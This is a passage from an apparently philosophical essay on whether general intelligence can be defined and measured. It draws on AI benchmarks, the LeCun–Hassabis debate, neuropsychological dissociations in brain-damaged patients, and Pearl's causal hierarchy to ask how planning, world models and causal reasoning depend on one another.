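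Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to devise, is "entirely subjective". This is slightly too strong, because they designed these reference machines to cause trouble and describe them as unnatural, and their results don't show that two natural machines would rank, for example, a person and Deep Blue differently. However, nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. But the choice of standard machine would then need justifying. The limit on program length would also have to be very tight, because a machine that makes AIXI follow a rule whenever the rule's expected reward is above 0.001 needs only about ten bits to imitate an ordinary machine.

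*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to motivate the mathematics. Without Occam's razor, Legg and Hutter would still need to weight environments unequally, but they would lose their reason for giving simple ones more weight.

### Learning instead of performance

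In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks. His measure adjusts for what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to get from that experience to the new tasks. He thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because with enough built-in knowledge or practice, a system can become skilled at any number of tasks and still be helpless with anything new.

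If two people reach the same standard at a card game, one after 10 games and the other after 1,000, a test of skill would give them the same score. The quicker learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, unless she grew up playing a similar game.

Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the benchmark compares solvers with an ordinary person facing a new puzzle, and judges them by how little data they need, not how well they can eventually do. It also warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. This warning applies more to the benchmark than to the definition, which covers any scope of tasks. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker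 likes the definition but suspects that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" covers more than efficient learning.

A measure of learning still needs weights. If A picks up mazes quickly and card games slowly, and B does the reverse, their ranking again depends on how much each kind of task counts. Chollet accepts something close to this. He holds that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and that researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence and give the AI starting knowledge similar to a human's. His measure is therefore of humanlike generality, which is easier to defend than a measure of generality as such.

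### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics object that general intelligence is mathematically impossible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average when every possible problem is given the same weight.

For example, a lamp is either on or off on each of three nights, and a forecaster sees it on the first two and predicts the third. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, the rule "same as last night" is right in four of them. "The opposite of last night" is right in the other four, and no other rule does better or worse.

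Now suppose that lamps tend to stay as they are, so that each of the two sequences in which the lamp never changes has a weight of 1/4, and each of the other six has a weight of 1/12. Predicting "same as last night" is now right two-thirds of the time, and predicting the opposite is right one-third of the time.

The theorem depends on the equal weights. When every sequence is equally likely, an agent can't use the past to predict the future, so it can't learn. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because their weights are unequal. They concede that some other theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, but they know of none. The equal-weights theorem still shows that an agent must suit the regularities of its world to do well in it. No agent can be general without assumptions, but an agent can do well at many kinds of task in a world where its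 assumptions hold.

### LeCun, Hassabis and universal intelligence

LeCun's view that human intelligence is too specialised to count as general predates his podcast argument of December 2025. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he called the term AGI "kind of a misnomer". He went further in the podcast. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him as saying that people seem general to themselves because they can only apprehend the problems they can think of, and there are many that they cannot imagine. He also said that people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

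Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, meaning general-purpose computers, whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable. He found it amazing that people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

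In their February 2026 paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argue that people have neither kind of intelligence. People cannot act intelligently in every computable environment, and because their memory, time and attention are finite, they can learn only a tiny fraction of computable tasks. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

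Hassabis grants most of LeCun's premise that human abilities are limited and uneven, and his reply doesn't refute the rest. But the premise shows that people lack general intelligence only if "general" means "universal". Something can be general without being universal, just as a general store sells a much wider range of goods than a shoe shop without stocking everything.

The chess example rests on a confusion between breadth and level. Someone who plays chess badly, cooks passably and drives safely can do several kinds of things. If a computer beats her at chess, it plays at a higher level than she does, but she can still do as many kinds of things as before.

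LeCun's claim about problems that nobody can imagine is harder to assess. People can describe many problems that they can't solve, such as finding their way by echoes or multiplying hundred-digit numbers in their heads, so they know some of their limits. There may well be far more problems that nobody has thought of. In that case human abilities cover a tiny fraction of possible problems, but they could still cover far more than Deep Blue's.

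Goldfeder and colleagues' charge of circularity also holds, but only against people who define generality by human abilities. Hassabis appeals to computability instead, but that standard is too easy to meet. With unlimited memory, a cheap laptop could run any program, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. Running a program someone else supplied is also different from learning to solve the problem from data. And allowing a learner as much time as it needs ignores much of the difference between a quick learner and a hopelessly slow one.

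Hassabis's remark about hunting and gathering is a better argument. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that people adapt well only to the range of tasks they evolved for. Designing aircraft looks like a counterexample. They could reply that it draws on evolved abilities such as planning and abstract thinking, but a range defined that broadly would exclude few tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues' weakest premise comes from the no-free-lunch theorem. They argue that a definition covering everything computable is infeasible, because a finite amount of energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This follows only if the shares are equal and the tasks have nothing in common. An agent could devote half its effort to one task, a quarter to the next, and so on, and learning one task often helps with another. They note that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share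 a structure and can do harm when they conflict. Besides, Legg and Hutter's definition is a scale, and a scale can be useful for comparing agents even if none can reach the top.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger argument, based on how much computation planning takes. Even simplified planning problems can become intractable in the worst case, so we have no reason to expect planning in arbitrary environments to take little computation. An agent that deals with a restricted range of environments can exploit their structure and avoid the worst cases. The AI system AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on one scientific task, predicting the shapes of proteins. This is a good reason to expect specialists to outperform generalists at their specialities, but it doesn't show that no system can do well at many kinds of task.

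They propose replacing the concept of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. They say that this is close to Chollet's definition, except that they reject human intelligence as the benchmark and object to the word "general". But even if such a system consisted entirely of specialised modules, it would do well across many kinds of task, which is what most people mean by general intelligence.

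The proposal also needs to weight the tasks, because one system may learn protein tasks faster while another learns laundry faster. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks that humans can't do only if those tasks have "utility". They mention economic value and social agreement as ways to define utility, but leave the choice to others.

### Generality without a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the scale but keep the idea of generality. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they count it as more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. On this view, apes presumably have some general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling. People also have it, although they would achieve very little in interstellar space or the deep sea.

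Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against a scale of intelligence because they see no neutral way to choose how to sort and weight cognitive tasks. One person might sort all cognitive tasks into types, decide how much each type matters, and combine a system's results into an intelligence level of 3.56. Someone else could sort and weight the tasks differently and get a very different number from an equally plausible model.

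We can choose the weights to suit a purpose. A company buying a warehouse robot has good reason to give lifting more weight than poetry, but its scores will then measure suitability for the warehouse rather than generality. The choice of weights matters less when scores correlate. Human test scores correlate positively, so someone who does well on one reasonable mixture of tests will usually do well on another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we can't assume the same of other kinds of agent. Neither a high IQ score nor a bizarre mistake is enough to show whether a language model has broad abilities.

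The philosopher Tim Crane rejects the scale for a different reason. In an interview with Arnold, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), he argues that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. People can think or act intelligently or unintelligently, and whether someone is, say, emotionally intelligent depends heavily on the context. He concludes that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover and engineers to copy. He also denies that there is a scale with the philosopher David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, and therefore that there is such a thing as superintelligence.

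Evaluative concepts can still support rankings. Calling a bridge good is an evaluation, yet one bridge can be better than another in every respect that matters to engineers. Crane's case against a scale therefore depends more on his claim about context than on evaluation itself. He also accepts that there is a real question about what human cognitive capacities are. Whether planning requires causal reasoning is one such question, and it remains open even if he is right about the word "intelligent".

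### Agents that cannot be compared

We could rank agents without a single scale by calling one agent more general than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If each does better somewhere, neither ranks above the other. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering. Agents A and B are not comparable because one does better in the maze and the other in the card game. An agent that scored 0.95 in the maze and 0.85 in the card game would rank above both, however we weighted the two environments.

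A partial ordering is enough to make sense of superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such an intellect would outrank people on almost any weighting of those domains, so Crane's conclusion that superintelligence is impossible doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale.

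However, someone still has to decide which environments to include, and the most neutral choice, every computable environment, is useless. Leike and Hutter prove that under this choice no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, so no agent ranks above any other. For example, an agent that does nothing will beat any supposedly better rival in some environment. Once the two act differently, that environment gives the idle agent full reward forever and the rival none.

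A short list of environments avoids that result but still leaves most pairs of agents unranked. If two agents had even and independent chances of winning in each of ten environments, the chance that one of them would win in all ten is only 1 in 512. One agent is more likely to win in every environment when abilities correlate positively, so the ordering ranks the most pairs where abilities rise and fall together.

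The ordering also fails in an easy case. It does not rank a person above Deep Blue, because Deep Blue is better at chess. Yet Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". Their phrase suggests a better rule, that one agent ranks above another when all reasonable weightings agree. Suppose a person scores 0.3 at chess and 0.6 at everything else, while Deep Blue scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else. The person scores higher overall unless chess carries more than 46% of the weight, and nobody who wanted to measure generality would give chess that much weight.

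Under this rule, there is still no single scale, and people have to judge which weightings are reasonable. But they can say that one agent is more general than another, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel also want to do. The rule won't settle every comparison. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that today's language models are arguably much narrower than people, but that the answer depends on how one divides up environments and tasks.

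## Whether human mental abilities come apart

Brain damage can sometimes show how losing one mental ability affects another, which a table of test scores cannot. A stroke or an injury is a crude intervention. If it destroys one ability and leaves another unchanged, the surviving ability does not need the lost one, at least after the damage.

### How a double dissociation works

*Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* describes 30 patients with damage to the same tract of nerve fibres on the left side of the brain. Across the group, scores for naming pictures and repeating words correlated at 0.73. But one patient named 95% of the pictures and repeated only 60% of the words, while another named 28% of the pictures and repeated every word. Psychologists use the term double dissociation for a pair of cases like this, in which each patient has lost an ability that the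 other has kept.

Either patient alone would be much weaker evidence. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who walks normally but has trouble running, because running demands more of the same knee. Similarly, a patient might name pictures well but repeat words badly because repeating words is harder. But if that were the explanation, nobody should repeat words perfectly and name pictures badly.

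Two patients with opposite weaknesses may still have lost the same resource. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, warns that this can happen when two tasks depend on one resource in different ways. Suppose scores on the first task fall in proportion to the resource, while scores on the second stay high until half of it is gone and then collapse. A patient with 60% of the resource left might score 60% on the first task and 90% on the second, while a patient with 30% left might score 30% and 10%. In such a case, the patient with more of the resource left does better at both tasks. In a convincing double dissociation, each patient does better than the other at one task, as in the naming and repetition example.

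People conclude from a convincing double dissociation that neither ability requires the other and that separate mechanisms produce them. The second conclusion is much less secure. Chater, in *How much can we learn from double dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. It would be wrong to infer that people have separate systems for digesting prawns and peanuts. Nearly all the machinery is common to both foods, and a small chemical difference late in the process is enough to make someone allergic to one but not the other. The first conclusion still holds, because each person can eat one food without being able to eat the other.

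### Damage to networks without modules

David Plaut made a similar point with a neural network in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). The network learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. Concrete words such as "tent" had more features of meaning than abstract words such as "rent". A group of "clean-up" units helped the network settle on the right meaning, especially for concrete words, because these had more features. Abstract words depended more on the direct connections from the letters.

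In an artificial neural network that read words, removing connections from the letter units mainly impaired reading of abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired reading of concrete ones. Two patients show the same contrast. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words. The network had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words, though a psychologist who saw only its scores might have inferred that it did.

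Bullinaria replies that the two places Plaut damaged do contribute differently to concrete and abstract words, so the only disagreement is over whether to call them modules. But as Malharin and colleagues point out, random damage at either place could produce either deficit. They repeated the experiment with a simpler network, training ten versions and making ten copies of each to get 100 simulated patients. When they removed connections between letters and meanings, most patients did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete words at every level of damage. Damage to connections among the units for meaning harmed only concrete words, so even this simple network had developed some specialisation.

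None of the 100 simulated patients differed greatly from the others, so the simulation is weaker evidence than two patients with large, opposite deficits. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in another network as the tails of a bell curve. Anyone who searches enough patients will find two with opposite deficits, and patients are often reported because their cases are striking. Bullinaria adds that in a small network a single unit can act as a module. In larger networks with no specialised regions, he could produce a strong double dissociation only by carefully balancing two influences, such as how common and how regular an item is.

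These results weaken the case for separate parts more than the case for separable abilities. Plaut's network could still read many concrete words after losing most of its ability to read abstract ones. So two abilities can be separable even when an engineer could not change one of them alone by removing or adding a part.

Losing an ability also differs from never having had it. An adult who reasons well after losing language learned to reason while she still had it, so we can't tell from her case whether people need language to learn to reason.

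### Fodor's modules and central systems

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that only part of the mind is divided into modules, each of which handles one kind of information. He thought that perception and the basic processing of language were modular. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* lists other features of his modules, including being innate, hard-wired and encapsulated. An encapsulated module cannot use what the rest of the mind knows. Visual illusions suggest that perception is encapsulated, because two equal lines can still look unequal after you have measured them.

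He contrasted modules with central systems, which decide what to believe and what to do, and gave two reasons why central systems are hard to divide into modules. The first is that any belief may bear on any other. A doctor may trace a patient's rash to a new kitten, or to a change of soap at the factory where the patient works. A module that contained only facts about skin would not include either of these.

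The other reason is that people judge a belief by its fit with everything else they believe. If a neighbour says she saw a wolf in the park, whether to believe her depends on her eyesight, where wolves live, whether a zoo has lost one, and how many other beliefs would have to change if she were right. No fixed list of considerations would cover every such case.

Fodor's reasons show that central thought needs access to everything a person believes, but not that one mechanism does all the thinking. Several mechanisms could each use all of those beliefs, and one could fail while the others kept working. Patients might therefore lose one kind of reasoning and keep another even if Fodor is right about belief.

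### Massive modularity

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, rejected Fodor's view that the mind's central systems are not divided into modules. They argued that natural selection would have produced many specialised mechanisms, because success means something different in choosing food, choosing a mate and dealing with a cheat. In their view, a learner that started with no specialised knowledge would take too long to discover these differences. The view that modules make up most or all of the mind, including its central systems, is called massive modularity.

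Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, and typically fewer than a quarter of people get it. In another version, the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18, and the cards show "beer", "cola", "25" and "16", with a person's drink on one side and their age on the other. In versions like this, about three-quarters of people correctly choose "beer" and "16". Cosmides and Tooby attributed the difference to a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats.

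Critics answer that the puzzles differ in more than their subject. In the letter puzzle, people have to work out whether a rule is true, while in the beer puzzle they have to find who is breaking one. Dan Sperber and colleagues also got high success rates on puzzles that didn't involve cheating, by changing the wording to make the right cards seem relevant. Cosmides and Tooby have some support from a man with brain damage, who they and their colleagues reported in 2002 reasoned normally about safety precautions but badly about social exchange. But that is a single dissociation, so social exchange may just have been harder for him.

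Fodor raised a more general objection in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). Before a cheat detector can operate, some mechanism has to recognise that the situation involves a social exchange. If that mechanism can classify situations of every kind, the mind has a general mechanism after all. Defenders can reply that every module might receive information about every situation and respond only to its own kind. That avoids a general classifier, but it does not explain how people weigh the modules' conflicting outputs.

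The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends massive modularity by weakening the definition of a module. In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), he treats modules as distinct processing systems that can be damaged separately, and does not require them to be encapsulated in Fodor's sense. This makes the view easier to defend, but brings it close to the claim that the mind has many interacting parts, which few people would deny. Bullinaria notes that one rival definition drops every feature Fodor insisted on, and suggests not using the word "module" at all.

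Carruthers has also proposed that people use sentences of their natural language to combine information from different modules. If so, losing language should seriously impair reasoning across subjects.

### Reasoning without language

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, tested two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, both had extensive damage to the language areas on the left side of the brain. They could not reliably work out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin".

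In one task, S.A. and G.S. saw a list of numbers and a second list made from it, such as 5, 7 and then 7, 5, 7. They had to guess the rule and could test their guesses on new lists. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from healthy people. In a test of finding the missing piece in a pattern of shapes, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

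Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of healthy adults, in groups of 17 to 23. The language areas were more active when people worked out a rule than when they applied one, but this difference was only about a sixth as large as the difference between reading sentences and reading nonsense words. Harder deductions did not detectably raise activity in these areas. Scans alone cannot show whether the tasks need the language areas, because an area can respond during a task without being necessary for it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language areas respond when people understand pictured events but are not necessary for understanding them.

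Earlier work found similar results for other kinds of reasoning. Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported in 2005 that three men with severe loss of grammar could still calculate. They could do subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, but couldn't use word order to understand a sentence. *Science without grammar* (Varley, 2009) examined causal understanding and the forming and testing of hypotheses in severe aphasia, and Kean and colleagues cite intact causal reasoning in such patients. *Language and thought are not the same thing* (Fedorenko and Varley, 2016) reviewed people who could barely understand or produce language, many of whom could still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and find their way around.

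The best objection is that researchers choose patients who may still be able to talk to themselves silently. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* suggests that people with severe loss of grammar can do this. It reports that they do relatively well on reasoning tests, but that people who have also lost the meanings of words do badly. The objection applies to S.A., who in an earlier study could not name any pictures aloud but named 24 out of 60 in writing and matched words to pictures well.

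Kean and colleagues reply that strokes often damage neighbouring areas together, so a patient may lose both words and reasoning without one loss causing the other. That is a good explanation of the correlation, but it doesn't show that S.A. reasons without words. There is strong evidence that adults can reason without grammar, but weaker evidence that they can reason without words. This evidence doesn't refute Carruthers, since solving a puzzle about number lists doesn't require combining information from different subjects.

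Kean and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two patients and did not test whether children need language to learn to reason. S.A. also fell ill at 45, so his brain had 33 years to reorganise, compared with only about two for G.S.

The scans also showed that working out rules engaged the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many difficult tasks, while deduction from sentences such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow" engaged other areas. Fodor's claim about central systems concerns cases like the rash and the wolf, where outside knowledge matters. This finding doesn't count against it, because no outside knowledge bears on whether a deductive conclusion follows.

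### High test scores and unfinished errands

In 1991 the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal brain injuries and normal IQ scores who had great trouble organising everyday activities. According to *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients and healthy controls*, the patients also did well on a wide range of standard tests of executive function. Shallice and Burgess then gave them two less structured tasks. One was to run errands in a shopping area while following simple rules. The other was to divide a short period among six pieces of work, none of which they had time to finish. The patients did badly at both, although each step was easy.

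*The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* describes EVR, an accountant who kept an IQ of over 130 after frontal lobe surgery but took hours over simple tasks and could no longer do his job properly. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, a 2025 review, describes an architect who scored average or better on many tests after brain damage but could no longer produce designs.

*A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* notes that researchers have suggested people with frontal damage may have had normal IQs because older tests measured fluid reasoning poorly and so missed its loss. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* reports a more direct check. In several groups of patients, lower fluid intelligence fully explained poor performance on card sorting and listing words, but it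 did not explain poor performance on managing several tasks.

Some of that is in dispute. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory in Frontal Patients* found that patients with frontal lobe damage were still worse at listing words after adjusting for fluid intelligence. Their deficit was 1.30 standard deviations for listing words and 0.46 for fluid intelligence. The study's two executive tests were listing words and naming colours, so it has no bearing on the evidence that people can lose the ability to juggle several tasks without a matching loss of fluid reasoning.

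It is harder to say whether these patients have lost long-term planning. Some people with frontal damage can describe a sensible course of action and then fail to follow it. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes a related failure, in which patients break rules they understand. Such a patient may still be able to work out a plan but not to follow it. If planning means choosing present actions to serve a distant goal, she has lost part of it. The architect seems to have lost more, since he could not produce the designs.

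### Memory, imagination and what might have been

Before he co-founded DeepMind, Hassabis studied amnesia as a neuroscientist. In 2007 he and his colleagues reported on five people with amnesia and damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. The researchers asked them to imagine new situations, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and describe them in detail. Four of the five did much worse than healthy people. According to *From memory to prospection*, some patients could imagine only the sky. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* explains that the patients' main problem was fitting the elements of a scene into a coherent space.

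A shared cause might explain why memory and imagination failed together. Hassabis and colleagues proposed that remembering an event, imagining one and navigating all involve constructing a scene. A rival theory is that imagination depends on memory because it recombines remembered details.

*Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) describes the fifth patient, P01, as densely amnesic, with half the normal volume in both hippocampi, yet unimpaired at imagining. His case suggests that imagining a scene doesn't require a normal memory for events. However, what remained of his hippocampi was still active, and he kept some ability to recognise things, so he may have had enough memory to supply the details. One group reported that another patient, HC, who has had amnesia since early life, could not construct future events, while a second group reported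 that she could.

Amnesia seems to do less harm to reasoning about how events could have gone differently. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) gave patients with hippocampal damage two tasks that did not depend on personal memories. The patients could change the order of events, add new elements and work out plausible alternatives about as well as healthy people, though they tended to avoid alternatives that required them to picture a space. So a person can lose the kind of world model that takes the form of a scene and keep much of the ability to reason about changes. This does not show that she could reason this way without any world model, because she still has to know what would follow from each change.

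### Damage that lowers many abilities at once

If every ability had its own mechanism, damage to one small area of the brain should not lower performance on many kinds of test. In 2010, Jan Gläscher and colleagues looked for areas where damage does have this effect by comparing brain scans and IQ test scores from 241 patients. They linked lower scores on the common factor, *g*, to damage in a limited network of frontal and parietal regions, mostly on the left, including the front tip of the left frontal lobe and the fibres connecting the regions.

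In the same year Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues studied 80 patients and found that loss of fluid intelligence was associated with damage to the multiple demand network. In 2018 Woolgar, Fedorenko and others again studied 80 patients, measuring how much of each injury fell within that network and how much within the language areas. Damage to the multiple demand network, but not to the language areas, predicted loss of fluid intelligence. The reverse was true for difficulty producing words. This double dissociation holds across a whole group, so it doesn't depend on picking two unusual patients.

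The studies differ on where in the brain damage impairs intelligence most. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, linked impairment mainly to damage in the right frontal lobe. The findings may differ partly because many of Gläscher's tests were verbal, whereas Cipolotti and colleagues used patterns of shapes.

These findings are better evidence of a shared cause than correlations among healthy people are, because the brain damage came before the loss of ability. They fit the idea that a small group of executive processes limits performance on many tests. But a network covering several regions could contain several processes, and strokes damage too large an area to show whether the shared cause is one process or several.

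### Which abilities separate

An ability that seems to be a single thing can also have parts that are lost separately. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* reports patients who lost arithmetical facts but kept procedures, and others who lost procedures but kept facts. One man with dementia had lost most of his arithmetical facts but was outstanding at number Sudoku. So the fact that mathematical ability can survive the loss of another ability isn't enough to make it a basic component of intelligence.

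| Ability lost | Ability kept | Has the reverse appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Logic, arithmetic and causal reasoning | Yes for fluid reasoning and word production, across a group |
| Organising open-ended tasks | Solving problems on tests | Not in these studies |
| Imagining coherent scenes | Reasoning about what might have been | Not in these studies |
| Arithmetical facts | Arithmetical procedures | Yes |

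Memory for events and the ability to imagine scenes usually fail together, with P01 as the clearest exception. Fluid reasoning and card sorting have not clearly failed independently, since the loss of one accounts for poor performance at the other. None of these patients had lost the ability to predict the results of their actions while keeping the ability to plan.

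## What causal reasoning, world models and planning require of one another

No patient in these studies kept the ability to plan after losing the ability to predict the effects of their actions. This may be because planning partly consists of making such predictions, in which case no such patient could exist.

People who list what AI still lacks tend to overlook this possibility. In a January 2025 interview, Hassabis named reasoning, hierarchical planning (dividing a large goal into smaller ones) and long-term memory among the attributes missing from AI models. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a year later he still wanted better long-term memory, reasoning and planning, along with the ability to learn continuously and from only a few examples.

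Hassabis can list capacities without supposing that they are separate parts, just as a doctor can list a cough and a fever without supposing that they have separate causes. But it is easy to read his lists as implying separate parts. One proposal is that forecasters should estimate separately when each missing capacity will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three capacities a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance of having all three by then is 12.5% if they are independent, but 50% if none can arrive without the others.

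LeCun has argued that planning depends on predicting the consequences of actions. If he is right, prediction and planning are not separate capacities. Some critics go further and suggest that planning, world models and causal reasoning are aspects of one competence.

### The argument in three premises

1. Planning involves comparing the outcomes of possible actions.
2. Predicting those outcomes takes a world model.
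3. A model of what actions bring about has causal content.

If all three claims are true, anything that can plan has a world model and some causal knowledge, so no engineer could add planning to a system that had neither. The argument doesn't cover long-term memory, which could still be a separate capacity.

The first premise is close to what "planning" means. A cook who follows a recipe takes many steps that depend on one another to make dinner, but the person who wrote the recipe did the planning. To plan the dinner herself, the cook would have to choose steps because of what they lead to.

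The second premise is easy to accept if a world model can be information in any form. A traveller can plan a journey from a printed timetable without picturing any of the stations, and under this broad definition the timetable's contents are part of her world model. The premise would be much more doubtful if "world model" meant a detailed inner simulation.

Most of the dispute concerns the third premise, because a system can be very good at prediction and know nothing about causes.

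### What a barometer can and cannot tell a planner

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a barometer reads low on 84% of rainy days and 9% of dry ones. Then

P(rain | low reading) = (0.3 × 0.84) / (0.3 × 0.84 + 0.7 × 0.09) = 0.8.

Observing a low barometer reading raises the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.8. But if someone forces the needle down, the probability of rain, P(rain | do(low reading)), is still 0.3. A farmer who wanted rain and planned with the 0.8 would force the needle down, even though this would not make rain more likely.

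These two probabilities belong to different levels of the ladder of seeing, doing and imagining. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, defines the levels by the kind of question each can answer:

- *Association*, P(y | x), is the probability of y given that we see x.
- *Intervention*, P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y if we bring about x.
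- *Counterfactual*, P(y_x | x′, y′), is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

The barometer is a harmless case, since nobody is tempted to make rain with one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe an imaginary drug for which seeing and doing point in opposite directions:

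- P(survival | drug) = 0.74, and P(survival | no drug) = 0.32.
- P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.25, and P(survival | do(no drug)) = 0.40.

In this example, doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. Only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure, and the drug helps resistant people but kills everyone else. The drug therefore looks good in the records. If a health official relied on those records and gave the drug to everyone, survival would fall to 25%, compared with 44% when doctors choose whom to treat.

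More records of the same kind would not help, because two different worlds could produce the same records. In both, half the patients take a treatment, half recover, and recovery is equally common with and without it. In the first world, the treatment does nothing. In the second, a quarter of all patients would recover only if they took it, but they happen not to take it. Treating everyone would leave recovery at 50% in the first world and raise it to 75% in the second.

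Experiments can also leave third-level questions, about what would have happened otherwise, unanswered. Suppose that in a perfect trial, half the patients recover and half die, both with and without the treatment. The treatment may have no effect on anyone, or half the patients may recover only with it and the other half only without it. If a treated patient dies, she would have died without the treatment in the first case but recovered without it in the second.

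Bareinboim and colleagues prove that associations never determine all the facts about interventions, and that facts about interventions almost never determine all the counterfactuals. "Almost never" means that a causal system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist, such as a lamp that always copies its switch, where experiments reveal all the counterfactuals.

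The theorem still allows people to learn about causes from records if they also have some causal assumptions. Suppose the official knows that doctors decide who gets the drug based only on blood pressure and chance. In the records, everyone with high blood pressure who took the drug survived, but only 1.64% of the other people who took it did. High blood pressure affects 23.75% of the population, so if everyone took the drug, 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 25% would survive, which is the correct figure.

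### How much causal knowledge a planner needs

The engineers' formula for a world model, P(s′ | s, a), has no "do" in it, so whether it describes the effects of actions depends on where its probabilities came from. If they came from observing doctors who knew something the records leave out, the formula can mislead as much as the drug's 74%. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because the rules alone determine the position after a move, whether you observe the move or make it.

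So the third premise needs a small correction. Planning well, other than by luck, requires knowledge at Pearl's second level. A planner uses its model to predict what its actions will bring about, and its plans are reliable only if those predictions are right. A system with the wrong numbers can still carry out the steps of planning, as the farmer does.

Planning doesn't require counterfactual reasoning. In the trial where half the patients recover either way, a doctor who can't tell the two kinds of patient apart will get the same results whatever she knows about counterfactuals. Asking what would have happened if she had acted differently may help her, especially when she is learning from a mistake, but she can choose a treatment without asking. "Causal reasoning" on a list of missing parts therefore covers at least two abilities, and planning requires only one of them.

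A planner's causal knowledge can also be very narrow. A chess program needs a model of how its own moves and its opponent's moves change the position, but not of how a physical board and pieces behave.

### Each pair in both directions

*World models and planning.* A system can have a world model without planning. For example, a hydrologist's computer model predicts the water level in a town for every setting of the sluice gates upstream, but it has no goal and never sets a gate. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes passive models, which learn how observations unfold, from models that predict how the environment responds to actions. An ordinary weather forecasting model would be a weaker example because it may be only passive, and a passive model isn't enough for planning.

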